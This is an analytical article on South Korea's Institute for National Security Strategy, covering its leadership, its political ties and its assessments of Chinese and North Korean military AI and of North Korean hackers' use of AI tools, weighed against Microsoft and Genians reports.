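# South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS) on military AI and AI security

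## The institute, its sponsor and its publications

The Institute for National Security Strategy (국가안보전략연구원, INSS) is a think tank in Seoul that researches diplomacy, security and defence for the South Korean government. The National Intelligence Service (NIS), South Korea's main intelligence agency, sponsors it. The institute has long studied North Korea, and its researchers now also write about artificial intelligence. They cover how China and North Korea use it militarily, the technological rivalry between the United States and China, and the policy South Korea should adopt in response. Most of this work is in Korean, so readers who don't know Korean depend largely on news reports of it.

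Two separate organisations also use the initials INSS: the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University in Washington, and the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv. Their papers on AI and defence often turn up in the same searches as the South Korean institute's.

### Status and leadership

In *'Former NIS Agent' Yuseong Ok, New Chairman of the National Security Strategy Institute*, a news report on two February 2023 appointments, Jang calls INSS "a government-funded research institute under the NIS" and says it does research at the government's request. The NIS is an intelligence agency, but INSS operates in public. It publishes under its own name and runs seminars, lectures and academic conferences, and its researchers sign articles elsewhere with their INSS titles.

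The institute has a chairman and a president. It was already using its present English name by 2008. Nam Sung-wook, a professor of North Korean studies at Korea University who has written books on the North's food shortages and collective farms, became president that year, according to the World Economic Forum's *Nam Sung-Wook* page. Yoo Seong-ok (spelled "Yuseong Ok" in Jang's headline) had worked in the North Korea departments of the NIS and its predecessor since 1986 and moved directly from there to the top post in February 2012. A reorganisation around November 2014 changed Yoo's title from director to president, and Yoo stayed until July 2016.

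A later president, Kim Ki-jung, came from the political science department of Yonsei University in Seoul. The Korea Economic Institute (KEI) in Washington lists American foreign policy, relations between Seoul and Washington, and "peace governance" on the Korean Peninsula among Kim's subjects on its contributor page, *Kim Ki-jung*. Kim retired in July 2022, and the post was empty until February 2023, when Han Seok-hee, another Yonsei professor and a former consul general in Shanghai, became president and Yoo returned as chairman. By August 2026 the president was Kim Sung-bae (김성배), who signed an agreement with an aircraft manufacturer for the institute, according to Choi (2026), *KAI, 국가안보전략연구원과 글로벌 방산시장 공략 위해 협력*.

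On its website, INSS divides its research into Korean Peninsula strategy, diplomatic strategy and "new security" (신안보), which includes AI and is usually called "emerging security" in English. The term reflects the idea that the end of the Cold War and the spread of digital technology expanded national security to cover data, networks and access to key technologies as well as missiles and submarines.

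### Issue Briefs, Strategic Reports and the journal

The INSS website lists six publication series. Most of the institute's writing on AI that the press covers comes from the short papers and policy studies.

An Issue Brief (이슈브리프) is a short paper on a current security question. It suits officials and journalists who want a judgement soon after an event. Because it is short, it has little room to present evidence, and its conclusions are likely to rest on a few cited facts.

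Strategic Reports (전략보고서) are longer policy studies with recommendations to the government. One example is the study on pacing AI, which INSS issued on 23 November 2026. Park (2026), in *INSS "한국, AI 속도조절 영향력 부족"*, an article for the technology news site ZDNet Korea, reports that the study defines the term, reviews the international debate and makes proposals for Seoul. A week earlier, the same site had covered an INSS report on North Korean hackers' use of AI. Park attributes the pacing study to the institute throughout and names no author, so readers of the article alone cannot tell which researcher made the judgements or what that person has published before.

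The academic journal *국가안보와 전략* (National Security and Strategy) was a candidate for the Korea Citation Index from 2008 to 2010 and a listed journal from 2011 to 2021, according to a Korea University library record. The index is the national register of scholarly journals, and the National Research Foundation admits a journal only after checking, among other things, how its editors review submissions. Volume 9 appeared in 2009 and volume 21 in 2021, so the journal dates from 2001 if it has always published one volume a year. Around 2010 it published four issues a year.

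The same record lists eight articles of 28 to 43 pages, published between 2009 and 2021. They cover economic reform in China, Vietnam and North Korea, the Seoul nuclear security summit, the long wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the theory of decisions in a crisis, and the uses of soft power. None is about AI. The closest is the most recent, a 2021 study by Kim Chang-seop and Lee Sang-jin on responding to new forms of encrypted communication that threaten security. Eight articles from one university's database are a small sample of two decades, and the journal may well have published work on AI that the database does not include. They do show that INSS publishes long scholarly articles by people outside its staff, on questions with no obvious bearing on immediate intelligence concerns.

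The checks behind the journal's Citation Index listing apply only to the journal. They do not show how INSS reviews its other publications, such as Issue Briefs and Strategic Reports, before release. A newspaper that writes "INSS found" may be citing any of these publications.

The remaining series are *국가전략연구* (National Strategy Research), *정세 포커스* (roughly, Situation Focus) and the institute's English-language journal, the *Journal of East Asian Affairs* (*JOEAA*). INSS also has an English version of its website. For AI, readers of English may find the researchers' writing for other outlets more useful.

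### Researchers who write on AI

So Jeong Kim (김소정), a senior research fellow, is one of those who publish in English. *US DoD AI Strategy and Its Implication for ROK*, Kim's commentary for the Korean Association of International Studies, is about the US Defense Department's plan for bringing AI into military operations. Kim presents the American approach as a model for South Korea because it combines battlefield analysis and logistics with ethical rules and cooperation with allies. Kim considers South Korea's own efforts in defence AI still limited, and proposes a comprehensive strategy and closer work between the government and private firms. Kim bases this policy advice on a published American document, so readers can check it against the source.

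Yoon Jung-hyun (윤정현) was an associate research fellow in INSS's emerging security research office in April 2024. In *인공지능과 국가안보* ("Artificial Intelligence and National Security"), an essay for the magazine of South Korea's Software Policy and Research Institute, Yoon (2024) starts from the claim that AI is both an asset for a state to protect and a means of attack. The essay then covers industrial competition, weapons, technical standards and trade controls, and disinformation.

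On weapons, Yoon distinguishes automation, in which a machine follows a prewritten program in a confined setting, from autonomy, in which an algorithm makes difficult decisions in an open, unstructured one. An autonomous weapon in this sense picks its own target and strikes with no human involved. Yoon objects that such weapons may be unable to meet the legal duty to tell combatants from civilians, and that leaving a life-or-death decision to a machine violates human dignity. In spring 2024, Yoon also judged that armies had good AI for recognising images and speech but none advanced enough to recommend a course of action to a commander. AI has advanced a long way since then.

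Yoon treats generative AI as a peacetime disinformation threat because anyone can use it and private companies develop it outside the reach of security agencies. Yoon supports this argument with two cases, the faked video of President Zelensky announcing Ukraine's surrender and the false report of an explosion at the Pentagon, after which, Yoon writes, the S&P index fell by 30 points. The essay dates the Pentagon hoax to May 2022 instead of May 2023, but the error does not affect the argument.

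Yoon's essay relies on public sources rather than information that only an intelligence service could hold. Its list of military uses of AI comes from a 2020 publication of NATO's science and technology organisation, and the rest of its evidence comes from policy announcements and news events. South Korea was to host the second international summit on responsible military AI in September 2024, and the essay ends by recommending that the government put the technology's global risks on the agenda and work through the details of each use so that the summit would not produce an empty declaration.

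### The question of independence

A think tank under an intelligence agency could know things that a university department does not, and INSS has had people with unusual experience. According to Jang, Yoo visited North Korea eight times as a representative to the Six-Party Talks on its nuclear programme, and drafted the agreement for an inter-Korean summit under President Roh Moo-hyun. Ritsumeikan University in Kyoto identifies Kim Dong Su as an INSS researcher and former North Korean diplomat, and lists his columns on the organisation of the North's army, its nuclear history and its foreign policy. Work done at the government's request is also more likely to reach someone who can act on it.

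It is less clear how much of this advantage carries over to AI. Experience negotiating with Pyongyang helps an analyst read the regime's intentions and understand how its institutions are structured, but it is little help in judging whether a North Korean laboratory can train a useful model or whether a Chinese weapon performs as its maker claims. For those questions, an INSS author needs technical evidence, which is often public, or secret reporting from the NIS.

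An analyst who has seen secret intelligence usually cannot cite it, so an unsourced sentence in an INSS paper might be a cautious paraphrase of good intelligence or a guess, and readers cannot tell which from the text. Giving the institute the benefit of the doubt because of its sponsor seems too generous, since the affiliation does not show that a given author saw anything secret, and intelligence can also be wrong. It is safer to judge a claim by the evidence printed with it and to treat an unsourced claim as the institute's opinion.

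Bang (2026), in *국정원 추진 9대 사이버보안 정책...AI방어팀 세계 첫 구축*, reports that the institute's sponsor, the NIS, set up a National AI Security Center in February 2025. The agency therefore has reason to welcome research that finds AI threats growing, but a charge of bias would need evidence of a pattern of exaggerated findings. The essays by Yoon and Kim do not fit such a pattern. Yoon gives as much care to the ethics of autonomous weapons as to hostile uses of AI, and Kim's main complaint is about South Korea's own lack of a strategy. Both wrote for outside outlets, however, where an author may have more freedom than in a paper that carries the institute's name. The pacing study is a better test in that respect, and its main finding, that South Korea has too little influence over the pace of AI development, is unflattering to the government that funded it.

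The institute's political ties are the most concerning part of its record. Yoo once headed the psychological warfare unit of the NIS. Under President Moon Jae-in, prosecutors charged Yoo with conspiring with Won Sei-hoon, a former NIS director, and others to post material online in favour of the government and ruling party of the day and against the opposition. A court sent Yoo to prison. President Yoon Suk Yeol's government granted Yoo a special pardon in December 2022, and within two months Yoo was chairman of INSS. Han, who became president of INSS on the same day, had worked on foreign strategy in Yoon's election campaign. These appointments make it harder to persuade sceptics that the institute keeps its distance from party politics.

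The institute's leadership seems to change with the party in power more than with the individual president. Nam's term began in 2008, the year conservatives regained the presidency after a decade out of office. Yoo, appointed under the conservative Lee Myung-bak, stayed for more than three years under Lee's conservative successor, Park Geun-hye. Kim Ki-jung left two months after Yoon Suk Yeol took over from the liberal Moon. This is the sequence one would expect if each party wanted its own people in charge, but four heads are too few to prove a rule, and an academic may retire for ordinary reasons.

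The NIS, the agency above INSS, has a similar history, with presidents nearly always choosing its chief from outside the service. Kim Cheong-jung (2026), in *[설왕설래] 법무장관 출신 국정원장*, a newspaper column from November 2026, counts 38 chiefs of the NIS and its two predecessors, up to and including Lee Jong-seok. Of these, 21 came from the military, seven from the law, four from the diplomatic or civil service, and two each from politics, academia and the agency itself.

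None of this shows that a change of government has altered what INSS writes about AI. Such an effect would most likely appear in the recommendations, for example on how closely Seoul should follow Washington on export controls or how open it should be to dialogue with Pyongyang. A new president is less likely to affect descriptions of a Chinese weapons test or a hacking operation, as long as the author cites sources that others can check.

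On 20 August 2026 INSS added a commercial tie to its political ones by signing a memorandum of understanding with Korea Aerospace Industries (KAI), which builds military aircraft. According to Choi, INSS will analyse how world events affect South Korean arms exports and study political and diplomatic conditions in potential buyer countries, and KAI will use the results to plan its sales abroad. The two will also hold seminars and do joint research on defence policy and its reform. Choi mentions no payment, and defence think tanks often work with manufacturers. The agreement matters most for any INSS paper that urges the government to buy or export more autonomous aircraft, because KAI could profit from that advice.

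## Doctrine, research papers and weapons tests as evidence on Chinese and North Korean military AI

Satellites can photograph a country's tanks and ships, but not the software in a command post or a drone. Analysts studying how far China and North Korea have brought AI into their armed forces therefore rely mostly on indirect evidence from military writing about future wars, scientific papers, and state media coverage of weapons tests. They can learn a good deal from these sources about what a government wants and what its engineers understand, but can rarely establish whether troops have a working system.

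### Intelligentized warfare in China

A brief search found no INSS papers on the Chinese military's use of AI. The institute may have written some, but without them there is no INSS argument about Chinese command systems or drones to examine here. The doctrine that such a paper would have to interpret is easier to find.

Chinese military writers call the coming form of war "intelligentized" (智能化战争), meaning that AI shapes command, sensing and weapons. Iida Masafumi explains the background in *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト* (2020), a study for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies. In 2013 the Academy of Military Science, a think tank of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), published an edition of *The Science of Strategy* that divided war into matter, energy and information. Mechanized armies won by using matter and energy to destroy people and equipment. Digital technology then gave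 information a larger role, in what Chinese writers called "informatized" war. They expect intelligentized war to come next.

According to Iida, PLA writers think AI and human commanders will make decisions together, each making up for what the other lacks. Uncrewed vehicles would do most of the fighting at the front, sometimes alongside crewed ones, while people moved to the rear to set strategy and direct campaigns. The battlefield would also extend to the "cognitive domain", the thinking of national leaders and commanders. The PLA writers think that whether these changes amount to a revolution depends on how far AI advances.

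In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) describe intelligentization as a top priority of Xi Jinping. They write that the PLA considers it essential to its goals, the most ambitious of which is to match or exceed the US military by mid-century. For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) reviewed more than 370 articles from the military newspaper *PLA Daily* and found high hopes for AI, but also worries about malfunctions, biased data, ethics and enemy manipulation. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) examined Chinese views of the technological obstacles to military AI and warned that it is difficult to get a full picture of where either the Chinese or the American military stands.

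Nouwens (2025) writes in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that nobody can accurately quantify or qualify how far the PLA has integrated AI applications into its current forces. This would be a problem for any INSS paper that inferred a threat to South Korea from doctrine. Suppose a paper claimed that Chinese drones over the Yellow Sea would soon choose targets without an operator. PLA articles could show that officers want such drones, and a procurement notice could show that a unit had sought to buy some, but neither would show that the supplier delivered them, that they worked, or that commanders trusted them to choose targets alone.

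### INSS's reports on North Korean AI research

INSS's work on North Korea is much more visible. Apart from its work on hacking, at least three INSS publications since November 2025 cover the country's AI technology. The descriptions of all three below rely on press reports, not the INSS texts.

The most substantial of them is dated 30 November 2025, according to Particle News' *North Korea Using Sanctioned NVIDIA GPUs to Accelerate AI for Cyber Operations*. The Shib Daily's *North Korea Uses Banned Nvidia GPUs to Supercharge Crypto Theft Efforts* gives its title in English as "Analysis of North Korea's AI Status and Policy Considerations". It is unclear who wrote it. crypto.news' *North Korea weaponizes banned GPU to steal more crypto* quotes Kim Min Jung (김민정), who heads INSS's Advanced Technology Strategy Center, but does not say Kim wrote the report.

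INSS examined North Korea's AI research and its possible uses, drawing partly on studies from North Korean institutes, including the Mathematics Research Institute of the Academy of Sciences. According to MLex's summary of the findings, *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025), North Korea has worked since the late 1990s on face recognition, multi-object tracking, speech synthesis and accent analysis. Its researchers favour lightweight algorithms that need little power and data. INSS thinks this work could help the state conduct real-time surveillance and hide identities, and help its hackers deceive their victims.

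The fullest English account, Parameter's *North Korea Uses Nvidia GPUs to Advance AI Research*, adds that North Korea has not deployed cutting-edge models. INSS also expected that cooperation with China and Russia could bring AI tools into use sooner. It advised closely watching North Korean research and the flow of technology into the country, including Nvidia's graphics cards.

Several outlets report that the North Koreans used a "GeForce RTX 2700", a card that Nvidia has never sold. The researchers probably used an RTX 2070, a gaming card from 2018. Because the outlets share this error, they probably relied on a single source, either the INSS text or an early news story, so the number of outlets repeating the claim doesn't make it more credible. Parameter and Particle News also place some of the research at "Pyongyang Lee University", which looks like a mistranslation of 평양리과대학, a university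 of natural sciences.

A follow-up INSS report on 15 June 2026 found that North Korea relies on older Nvidia cards and Qualcomm chips for AI with military, surveillance and cyber uses, according to NK News' *North Korea uses older Nvidia, Qualcomm tech to boost AI capabilities* (2026). NK News took this to suggest that North Korea can make some progress without advanced AI infrastructure.

Research from outside INSS supports the view that North Korea is working around shortages. Yun Hun-hui (2025), in *김정은 시대 북한의 사이버-AI 국가전략*, an article in a journal of North Korean studies, concludes that Pyongyang is deliberately developing AI and cyber capabilities as a single strategy. Yun also finds that North Korean researchers are held back by limited energy and hardware, and by a closed national network that leaves them short of data. Lightweight algorithms are to be expected under these conditions.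 They may show skill at adapting, but they also show that the researchers lack the means to do what better-equipped laboratories do.

### From a tracking paper to a drone

INSS's argument about object tracking illustrates how an analyst can infer a military threat from a scientific paper. A tracking program finds every person or vehicle in each frame of a video and matches them across frames, so that each keeps a single identity as it moves. According to Parameter, the North Korean work extends this to several video feeds, so that the program can recognise someone who moves from one camera's view to another's. INSS infers that North Korea could connect such a program to security cameras or drones to follow people in real time.

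This can only be true if the method works outside the researchers' own test videos. That is easy to believe, because programmers anywhere have been able to download good tracking software for years. For the same reason, the papers add little to what one should already assume about North Korea's abilities. They are more useful as evidence of what its scientists have chosen to work on and what equipment they used.

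The program also has to run on hardware that fits the job, and INSS has a reasonable case on this point. An algorithm that needs little computing power can run inside a camera or a small aircraft. The June 2026 report mentions chips from Qualcomm, which is best known for phone processors that are small and use little electricity.

The evidence becomes much thinner after this point. Software that follows pedestrians from a fixed camera needs new training images before it can follow camouflaged vehicles from a moving aircraft. To turn it into a weapon, engineers would have to link it to the flight controls and make it cope with smoke, jamming and lost video. The army would then have to buy it in quantity and train people to use it. MLex and Parameter mention no contract, captured drone or military unit that would show any of this happening. According to MLex, INSS says only that the models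 "could" support surveillance.

The evidence that North Korea has applied this research is stronger for security cameras than for drones. *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), published by 38 North, an American website on North Korean affairs, describes a Yalu River Technology Development Company flyer that appeared in North Korean media. The flyer advertises surveillance systems and network cameras that use deep neural networks, the models behind most modern image recognition. It is weak evidence of how well the products work, but it suggests that someone in North Korea has tried to turn this kind of research into a product, whereas no evidence as direct links the tracking papers to a drone.

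The army may still have such a drone. Military laboratories have good reason to keep their best work out of journals, so published research may understate North Korea's capabilities as easily as it overstates them. INSS is at least more cautious than 38 North's *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026), which treats AI as already integrated into the North's military programmes.

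South Korea's government may have better evidence that it keeps secret. On 29 October 2026 the NIS told members of the National Assembly's intelligence committee that North Korea had created an organisation to oversee the development of defence AI. Song (2026), in *국정원 "北, 국방 AI 기술 육성 총괄조직 신설"*, reports this from a briefing by Yoo Young-ha, a lawmaker on the committee. The claim comes from the NIS, not INSS, and outsiders cannot check it. If it is correct, North Korea is now organising its defence AI work centrally, which makes it more likely that laboratory research will be used in weapons. It does not show that any existing drone uses the tracking research.

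### A chatbot and its probable origin

Generative AI is a rare case in which what North Korean scientists published can be compared with what the country later produced. NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI* reports that a paper on generative AI in a Pyongyang journal attracted attention abroad in 2024. It also quotes an NIS official who saw "trends indicating efforts to develop their own generative AI". An analyst could have concluded from this that North Korea would soon train its own language model.

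On 26 November 2026, INSS published Issue Brief No. 919 on "지혜의 샘" ("Fountain of Wisdom"), the first generative AI chat program that North Korea has shown in public. Park reports for ZDNet Korea that INSS now considers it highly likely that the North modified a model released by a foreign company. If so, the 2024 paper was a sign of interest and understanding, but a poor guide to how the country would get a working system.

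INSS's judgement is plausible because training a large language model from scratch takes enormous amounts of text and computing power, which Yun's account suggests North Korea lacks. Adapting an existing model takes a small fraction of that. The best evidence would come from the program itself, for example if it made the same unusual errors as a known foreign model or split text into the same units.

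This conclusion makes North Korean researchers look less capable, but it is also uncomfortable for South Korea because it means that shortages of chips and data restrict them less than the 2025 report might suggest. A country that can adapt foreign models benefits whenever foreign companies release better ones. North Korea's army could also adapt foreign models for reading images or planning operations, though the existence of a civilian chatbot does not show that it has.

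### Drone and missile tests

North Korea's weapons tests look like more direct evidence of military AI than its scientific papers. Accounts of INSS's 2025 report mention drones only as a possible use for tracking research, so the tests are mainly useful for checking whether North Korea has used that research in drones.

In August 2024 Kim Jong Un visited a drone institute and watched a test of what state media called suicide drones, which destroy themselves when they hit a target. Benzinga, a financial news site citing Reuters, reported that the drones flew various preset routes before identifying and destroying targets that included a mock tank. Kim urged the researchers to add AI, which implies that these drones had little or none. Photographs showed at least four types. When reporters asked about the drones' resemblance to Russia's Lancet and Iran's Shahed, South Korea's Joint Chiefs of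 Staff said this needed more analysis.

Seven months later, state media announced that Kim had supervised a test of suicide drones with AI, according to Reuters' *North Korea leader Kim Jong Un touts AI suicide drones, early-warning aircraft*. Kim told the armed forces to give unmanned equipment and AI top priority. The change from August is striking, and engineers may have added some kind of automatic targeting in that time. Video of a successful strike cannot confirm this, because a drone hitting a tank looks the same whether software or a distant operator steers it.

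Other sources can also state the claim with more certainty when they repeat it. Reuters attributed the report of AI drones to state media. OECD's *North Korea Tests AI-Enabled Attack Drones, Orders Rapid AI Development* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a later test in September 2025 and states as fact that "AI-enabled attack drones" destroyed their targets. The entry's text is labelled as AI-generated. An analyst who cited the OECD for this would in effect be citing a North Korean announcement.

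On 26 May 2026 North Korea tested several new weapons together. State media said one of them, a tactical cruise missile, had AI-guided accuracy. This was reportedly the country's first use of AI in a missile, according to The Independent's *North Korea 'admits using artificial intelligence' in new missile test* (2026). In *Korean Peninsula Update, June 2, 2026* (2026), analysts at the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, used the official photographs to identify a modular launcher similar to the American HIMARS firing a Hwasong-11D ballistic missile, and a separate launcher with 22 tubes.

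Photographs can support findings of that sort, but they cannot show how a missile finds its target. "AI-guided" might mean that a neural network recognises a particular building, or it might be a new name for an old technique, since cruise missiles have compared camera images with stored pictures of the ground for decades. To tell which, analysts would need the guidance unit or a series of tests in which the missile faced decoys and unfamiliar scenery.

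Researchers at the Asan Institute for Policy Studies, another Seoul think tank that calls its papers Issue Briefs, differ in emphasis on how much to read into such displays. Cha (2025), in *최근 북한의 재래군사력 건설과 동아시아 안보 구도에의 영향*, points out that nobody has verified the performance of the North's new tanks, submarines and destroyers, or even confirmed that they carry their key equipment. Yang (2026), in *한국의 드론 안보*, argues that Pyongyang is trying to combine drones with AI in its own "kill chain" (the sequence from finding a target to striking it) and is changing its doctrine after fighting in Ukraine. These positions are compatible, because North Korea may be learning fast how to use drones in war even if the drones contain much less AI than state media advertise.

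### Technology from Russia

The agreement that Russia and North Korea signed on 19 June 2024 gives some support to INSS's expectation that Russia could speed up North Korean AI. It commits the two countries to cooperate in science and technology, and NK Insider reports that it mentions AI specifically. It does not show what Russia has actually handed over.

The best-documented Russian help to North Korea concerns technology other than AI. ISW's *Korean Peninsula Update, July 7, 2026* (2026) says that North Korean missiles performed poorly in Ukraine until Russian technical upgrades made them more accurate and less likely to fail in flight. A commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank in London, links the 2024 agreement to newer computer-controlled machine tools, which matter for automated missile production. It also says that the Ninth Party Congress named AI among North Korea's "special strategic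 assets", along with anti-satellite weapons and electronic warfare.

North Korea's missiles have become more accurate, but better components or repaired design faults could explain this just as well as AI guidance shared by Russia. The ISW analysts also think the North probably lacks the complex targeting infrastructure that precision strikes require. They say only that Russian experience could help it build such a capability.

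Scientific collaboration leaves a clearer record, since papers list their authors. 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) uses joint authorship to look for North Korean AI partnerships abroad, which matter legally because a 2016 UN Security Council resolution prohibits scientific and technical cooperation with the country. A shared paper proves that two researchers worked together but cannot show whether software or chips changed hands, and governments arranging a secret transfer would have no reason to publish one. Missile wreckage in Ukraine may be more informative, because investigators there can take apart a guidance unit and identify its processor.

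## Hacking incidents as evidence on North Korea's use of AI

Investigators of cyberattacks recover malicious files, fake documents and sometimes logs of what the attackers typed. This material can show which AI tools the attackers had. The public evidence on North Korean hackers' use of AI is therefore better than the evidence on AI in the country's drones.

### The "settled stage"

On 16 November 2026 ZDNet Korea covered an INSS study under a headline stating that North Korean hacking groups had entered a "settled stage" (정착 단계) of AI use. Edaily's *北 해킹조직, 악성코드 제작에도 AI 활용* (2026), published that evening, appears to describe the same study. According to its summary, the groups now routinely use AI for everything from researching targets to writing malicious code. A sophisticated attack therefore takes fewer people, which could make North Korea's hacking more dangerous. This account relies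 on that press coverage, not on the INSS text.

The Korean word 정착 describes a newcomer settling in a place or a practice taking root, so it suggests a habit more than a level of skill. A hacker who asks a chatbot to correct an English email every morning has settled into using AI without becoming much more dangerous. The headline names the stage but not the criteria a group must meet to reach it, and the meaning of the claim depends heavily on those criteria.

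INSS itself judged that the groups have reached this stage, but the observations behind that judgement probably come from elsewhere, because a think tank, unlike some companies, has no email service, antivirus customers or chatbot accounts through which to observe hackers. The NIS may share secret reporting with the institute, but the October NIS briefing that Song reported was about defence AI, so it does not support a claim about hackers. Microsoft and the South Korean security firm Genians have published evidence relevant to the claim.

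### Microsoft's eight groups

Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026), published on 29 October, reports that North Korean hacking groups are using more AI, though to varying degrees. The details here come from a summary by the security news site IntelFusions, *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026). Microsoft sorted eight groups into four stages of adoption, which are emerging, expanding, accelerating and operationalized. It placed Jade Sleet, Coral Sleet and Jasper Sleet in the top stage, meaning that AI is part of their whole workflow. Diamond, Onyx, Pearl and Sapphire Sleet were accelerating, Emerald Sleet was expanding, and none was still at the experimental first stage.

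In one week in June, Jade Sleet's hackers posed as recruiters for three fake companies, each with its own web domains and social media profiles. Microsoft inferred from the speed and range of this work that they were using generative AI to learn about their targets and approach more of them. It also found more than 100 PDF files that Onyx Sleet had tailored to particular targets in August and September, many of them for phishing attacks on South Koreans. The files' metadata showed that the group had made dozens at a time within minutes. Jasper Sleet, which places North Koreans in remote IT jobs under false names, uses AI to write their CVs and interview answers and to keep the stories of several invented workers consistent.

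Microsoft says it is highly likely that an AI platform produced the PDFs, and likely that Sapphire Sleet used AI in an August attack whose malware was much better than the group's earlier work. It says only that Emerald Sleet may have used AI-generated voice and video. It also concludes that people still direct all these operations.

The October analysis does note that Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet had just begun to use ARTEX, an open-source AI agent built for penetration testing, in which a security team tries to break into a system to find its weaknesses. In March, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) had found that most malicious use of AI still consisted of generating text, code or media. In September, *북한 해커도 AI로 무장…"연말 AI 에이전트 공격 가시화"* (Kim Dong-won, 2026) had already reported a forecast by South Korean observers that attacks using AI agents could begin in earnest by the end of the year.

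### Kimsuky's workshop

In an August 2026 report, Genians looked in more depth at one group, Kimsuky, which it links to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, a North Korean intelligence agency. Over several months, the firm's analysts studied logs from servers that the group used to control infected computers. The hackers also used these servers to test malware, store stolen data and study AI.

The analysts found three programs for running language models on one's own machine, which lets a user ask questions without sending them to an outside company. One program had left behind key files that it creates only when someone first launches it, so the hackers had run it as well as downloaded it. Another had left the kind of database it builds when a user gives a model a folder of documents to search before answering. Genians warns that hackers could use this method to pick out valuable files from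 a large stolen haul. The database shows that the hackers in this case had set up the feature, but not how well it worked or what they gained from it.

Kimsuky's hackers used commercial services too. The logs show someone typing a question about security software in Korean, translating it into English with Google Translate and pasting the result into ChatGPT. They also show the group working in Cursor, an AI coding assistant. Many of the saved files were Korean-language tutorials, some for beginners. Genians found no large training datasets or newly trained models, and judged that the group was in a "research and knowledge acquisition stage".

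The hackers in these incidents mostly used foreign products that anyone can download or subscribe to, and North Korea's own AI research played little visible part. Kimsuky, for example, had stored OpenAI's Whisper model, which turns recordings into text, and a Korean guide to using it. INSS's 2025 report had suggested that the country's work on face recognition and speech synthesis could help its hackers deceive people. The reliance on foreign products fits INSS's later judgement that North Korea's chatbot is probably a modified foreign model, and it suggests that the country's scientific papers are a poor guide to what its hackers can do.

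### Settled, or still learning?

Genians's description of Kimsuky as a group still learning seems to contradict INSS. Microsoft, using different evidence, also found Kimsuky at a fairly early stage. It ranked Emerald Sleet, its name for activity that overlaps with Kimsuky, lowest of the eight groups.

INSS could still be right, because a group may use AI routinely for one task and still be a beginner at another. Genians reports that Kimsuky has steadily used AI-written documents as bait since the start of 2026, while its attempts to build language models into its own software were still at the tutorial stage. The group's use of AI therefore looks established if a study counts everyday help with writing, but not if the study looks for AI inside the group's malware.

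Kimsuky's use of AI may also have advanced since Genians studied it. In September, Seoul Shinmun's *北, AI 에이전트로 '자동 해킹 공격'* (2026) reported that a security firm had found traces of an AI coding agent in one of the group's recent attacks, including records from the agent and, apparently, unfilled placeholder text. The firm concluded that AI was starting to automate the hacking itself. The unfilled placeholders suggest that nobody read the file before sending it, which is good evidence that the work was automated but not that it was done well.

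For these reasons, assigning all North Korean groups to a single stage seems too coarse. "Settled" describes Jasper Sleet's fake job applicants well, but it is less apt for hackers who were saving beginners' guides to machine learning.

### Fewer hackers or more attacks

The incidents give some support to INSS's point about manpower. Tailoring dozens of documents by hand would take a person days, but Onyx Sleet's hackers did it in minutes. If each hacker gets more done, North Korea can either mount the same number of attacks with fewer people or keep all its hackers and attack more often. More attacks would be worse for South Korea, and IntelFusions's description of the fake-worker scheme as unchanged except in volume suggests that this is what North Korea is choosing. Neither company counts the people in a group, so their evidence cannot show that any team has shrunk.

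The evidence that these smaller teams could mount *sophisticated* attacks is weaker. Most of the documented uses make familiar frauds easier to carry out. Genians found that Kimsuky's methods of breaking into computers had changed little over the years. *Microsoft Says Chinese and North Korean State Hackers Are Now Running AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports Microsoft's view that ARTEX introduces no new techniques but makes known ones faster. In some cases, attackers went from a first probe to privileged access within minutes. An unskilled hacker with such a tool might do what used to take an experienced one, which is close to what INSS claims. Sapphire Sleet's improved malware would be a better example of greater skill if Microsoft were surer that AI was responsible.

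These incidents don't show that AI led to more successful attacks. An analyst would need to know how many people a group approached before and after it adopted AI, and how many of them it fooled. If a group sends ten times as many emails and each is half as likely to work, it gets five times as many victims. But if email filters start detecting the mass-produced format, it might get fewer victims than before. Investigators would find the same PDFs whether the number of victims rose or fell.

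### Traces of AI and hidden use

Even whether AI made a particular file is often a matter of judgement. The hackers must have used some form of automation to create dozens of PDFs within minutes, but an ordinary script can insert names into a template just as quickly. The case for a language model is stronger if the text changes to suit each target. Genians has the same difficulty with two English-language decoys from March 2026. Their metadata shows creation times just after five in the morning, 13 days apart, and has the name of a software library in the author field. Programmers were using that library to generate Word files long before ChatGPT existed. The firm's other clues, such as polished layouts and emoji in the headings of other decoys, are at most suggestive.

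The keystroke logs are much stronger evidence, but they also have gaps. In one entry, the writer asks for a careful check of some data for passwords and cryptocurrency wallet details, and adds a plea not to be careless. This reads like a request to a chatbot, but Genians reports that it found no record of anyone submitting it to one. The entry's North Korean spellings help identify the writer, especially since the writer kept them when correcting the text.

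Undetected hackers are a bigger problem for INSS's claim, because the evidence comes disproportionately from careless ones. Genians could describe Kimsuky's experiments because the group ran them on the same servers it used for attacks. A more disciplined group would keep its AI work on a separate machine. If that machine ran models locally, OpenAI or Google would have no account to inspect, so the companies could see less AI use even as the hackers came to depend on it more. Some undetected groups may also have tried AI and found little use for it. The known cases are not enough to establish what share of North Korea's hackers relies on AI.

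Much of the practical advice applies whatever these incidents show about North Korea's use of AI. Microsoft tells employers to contact references by phone or video and to be suspicious of a job candidate who cannot appear on camera across several interviews. Genians recommends judging a file by what it does on a computer, since AI removes the clumsy wording and spelling mistakes that used to reveal phishing.

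### How many independent sources

Genians ends its report by explaining how its own product detects such behaviour, and Microsoft recommends features of its security software. Both companies profit when customers worry about hackers with AI. They deserve some credit for reporting limits on the hackers' use of AI, which weaken their sales pitch, such as the lack of model training at Kimsuky and Microsoft's observation that humans are still in control.

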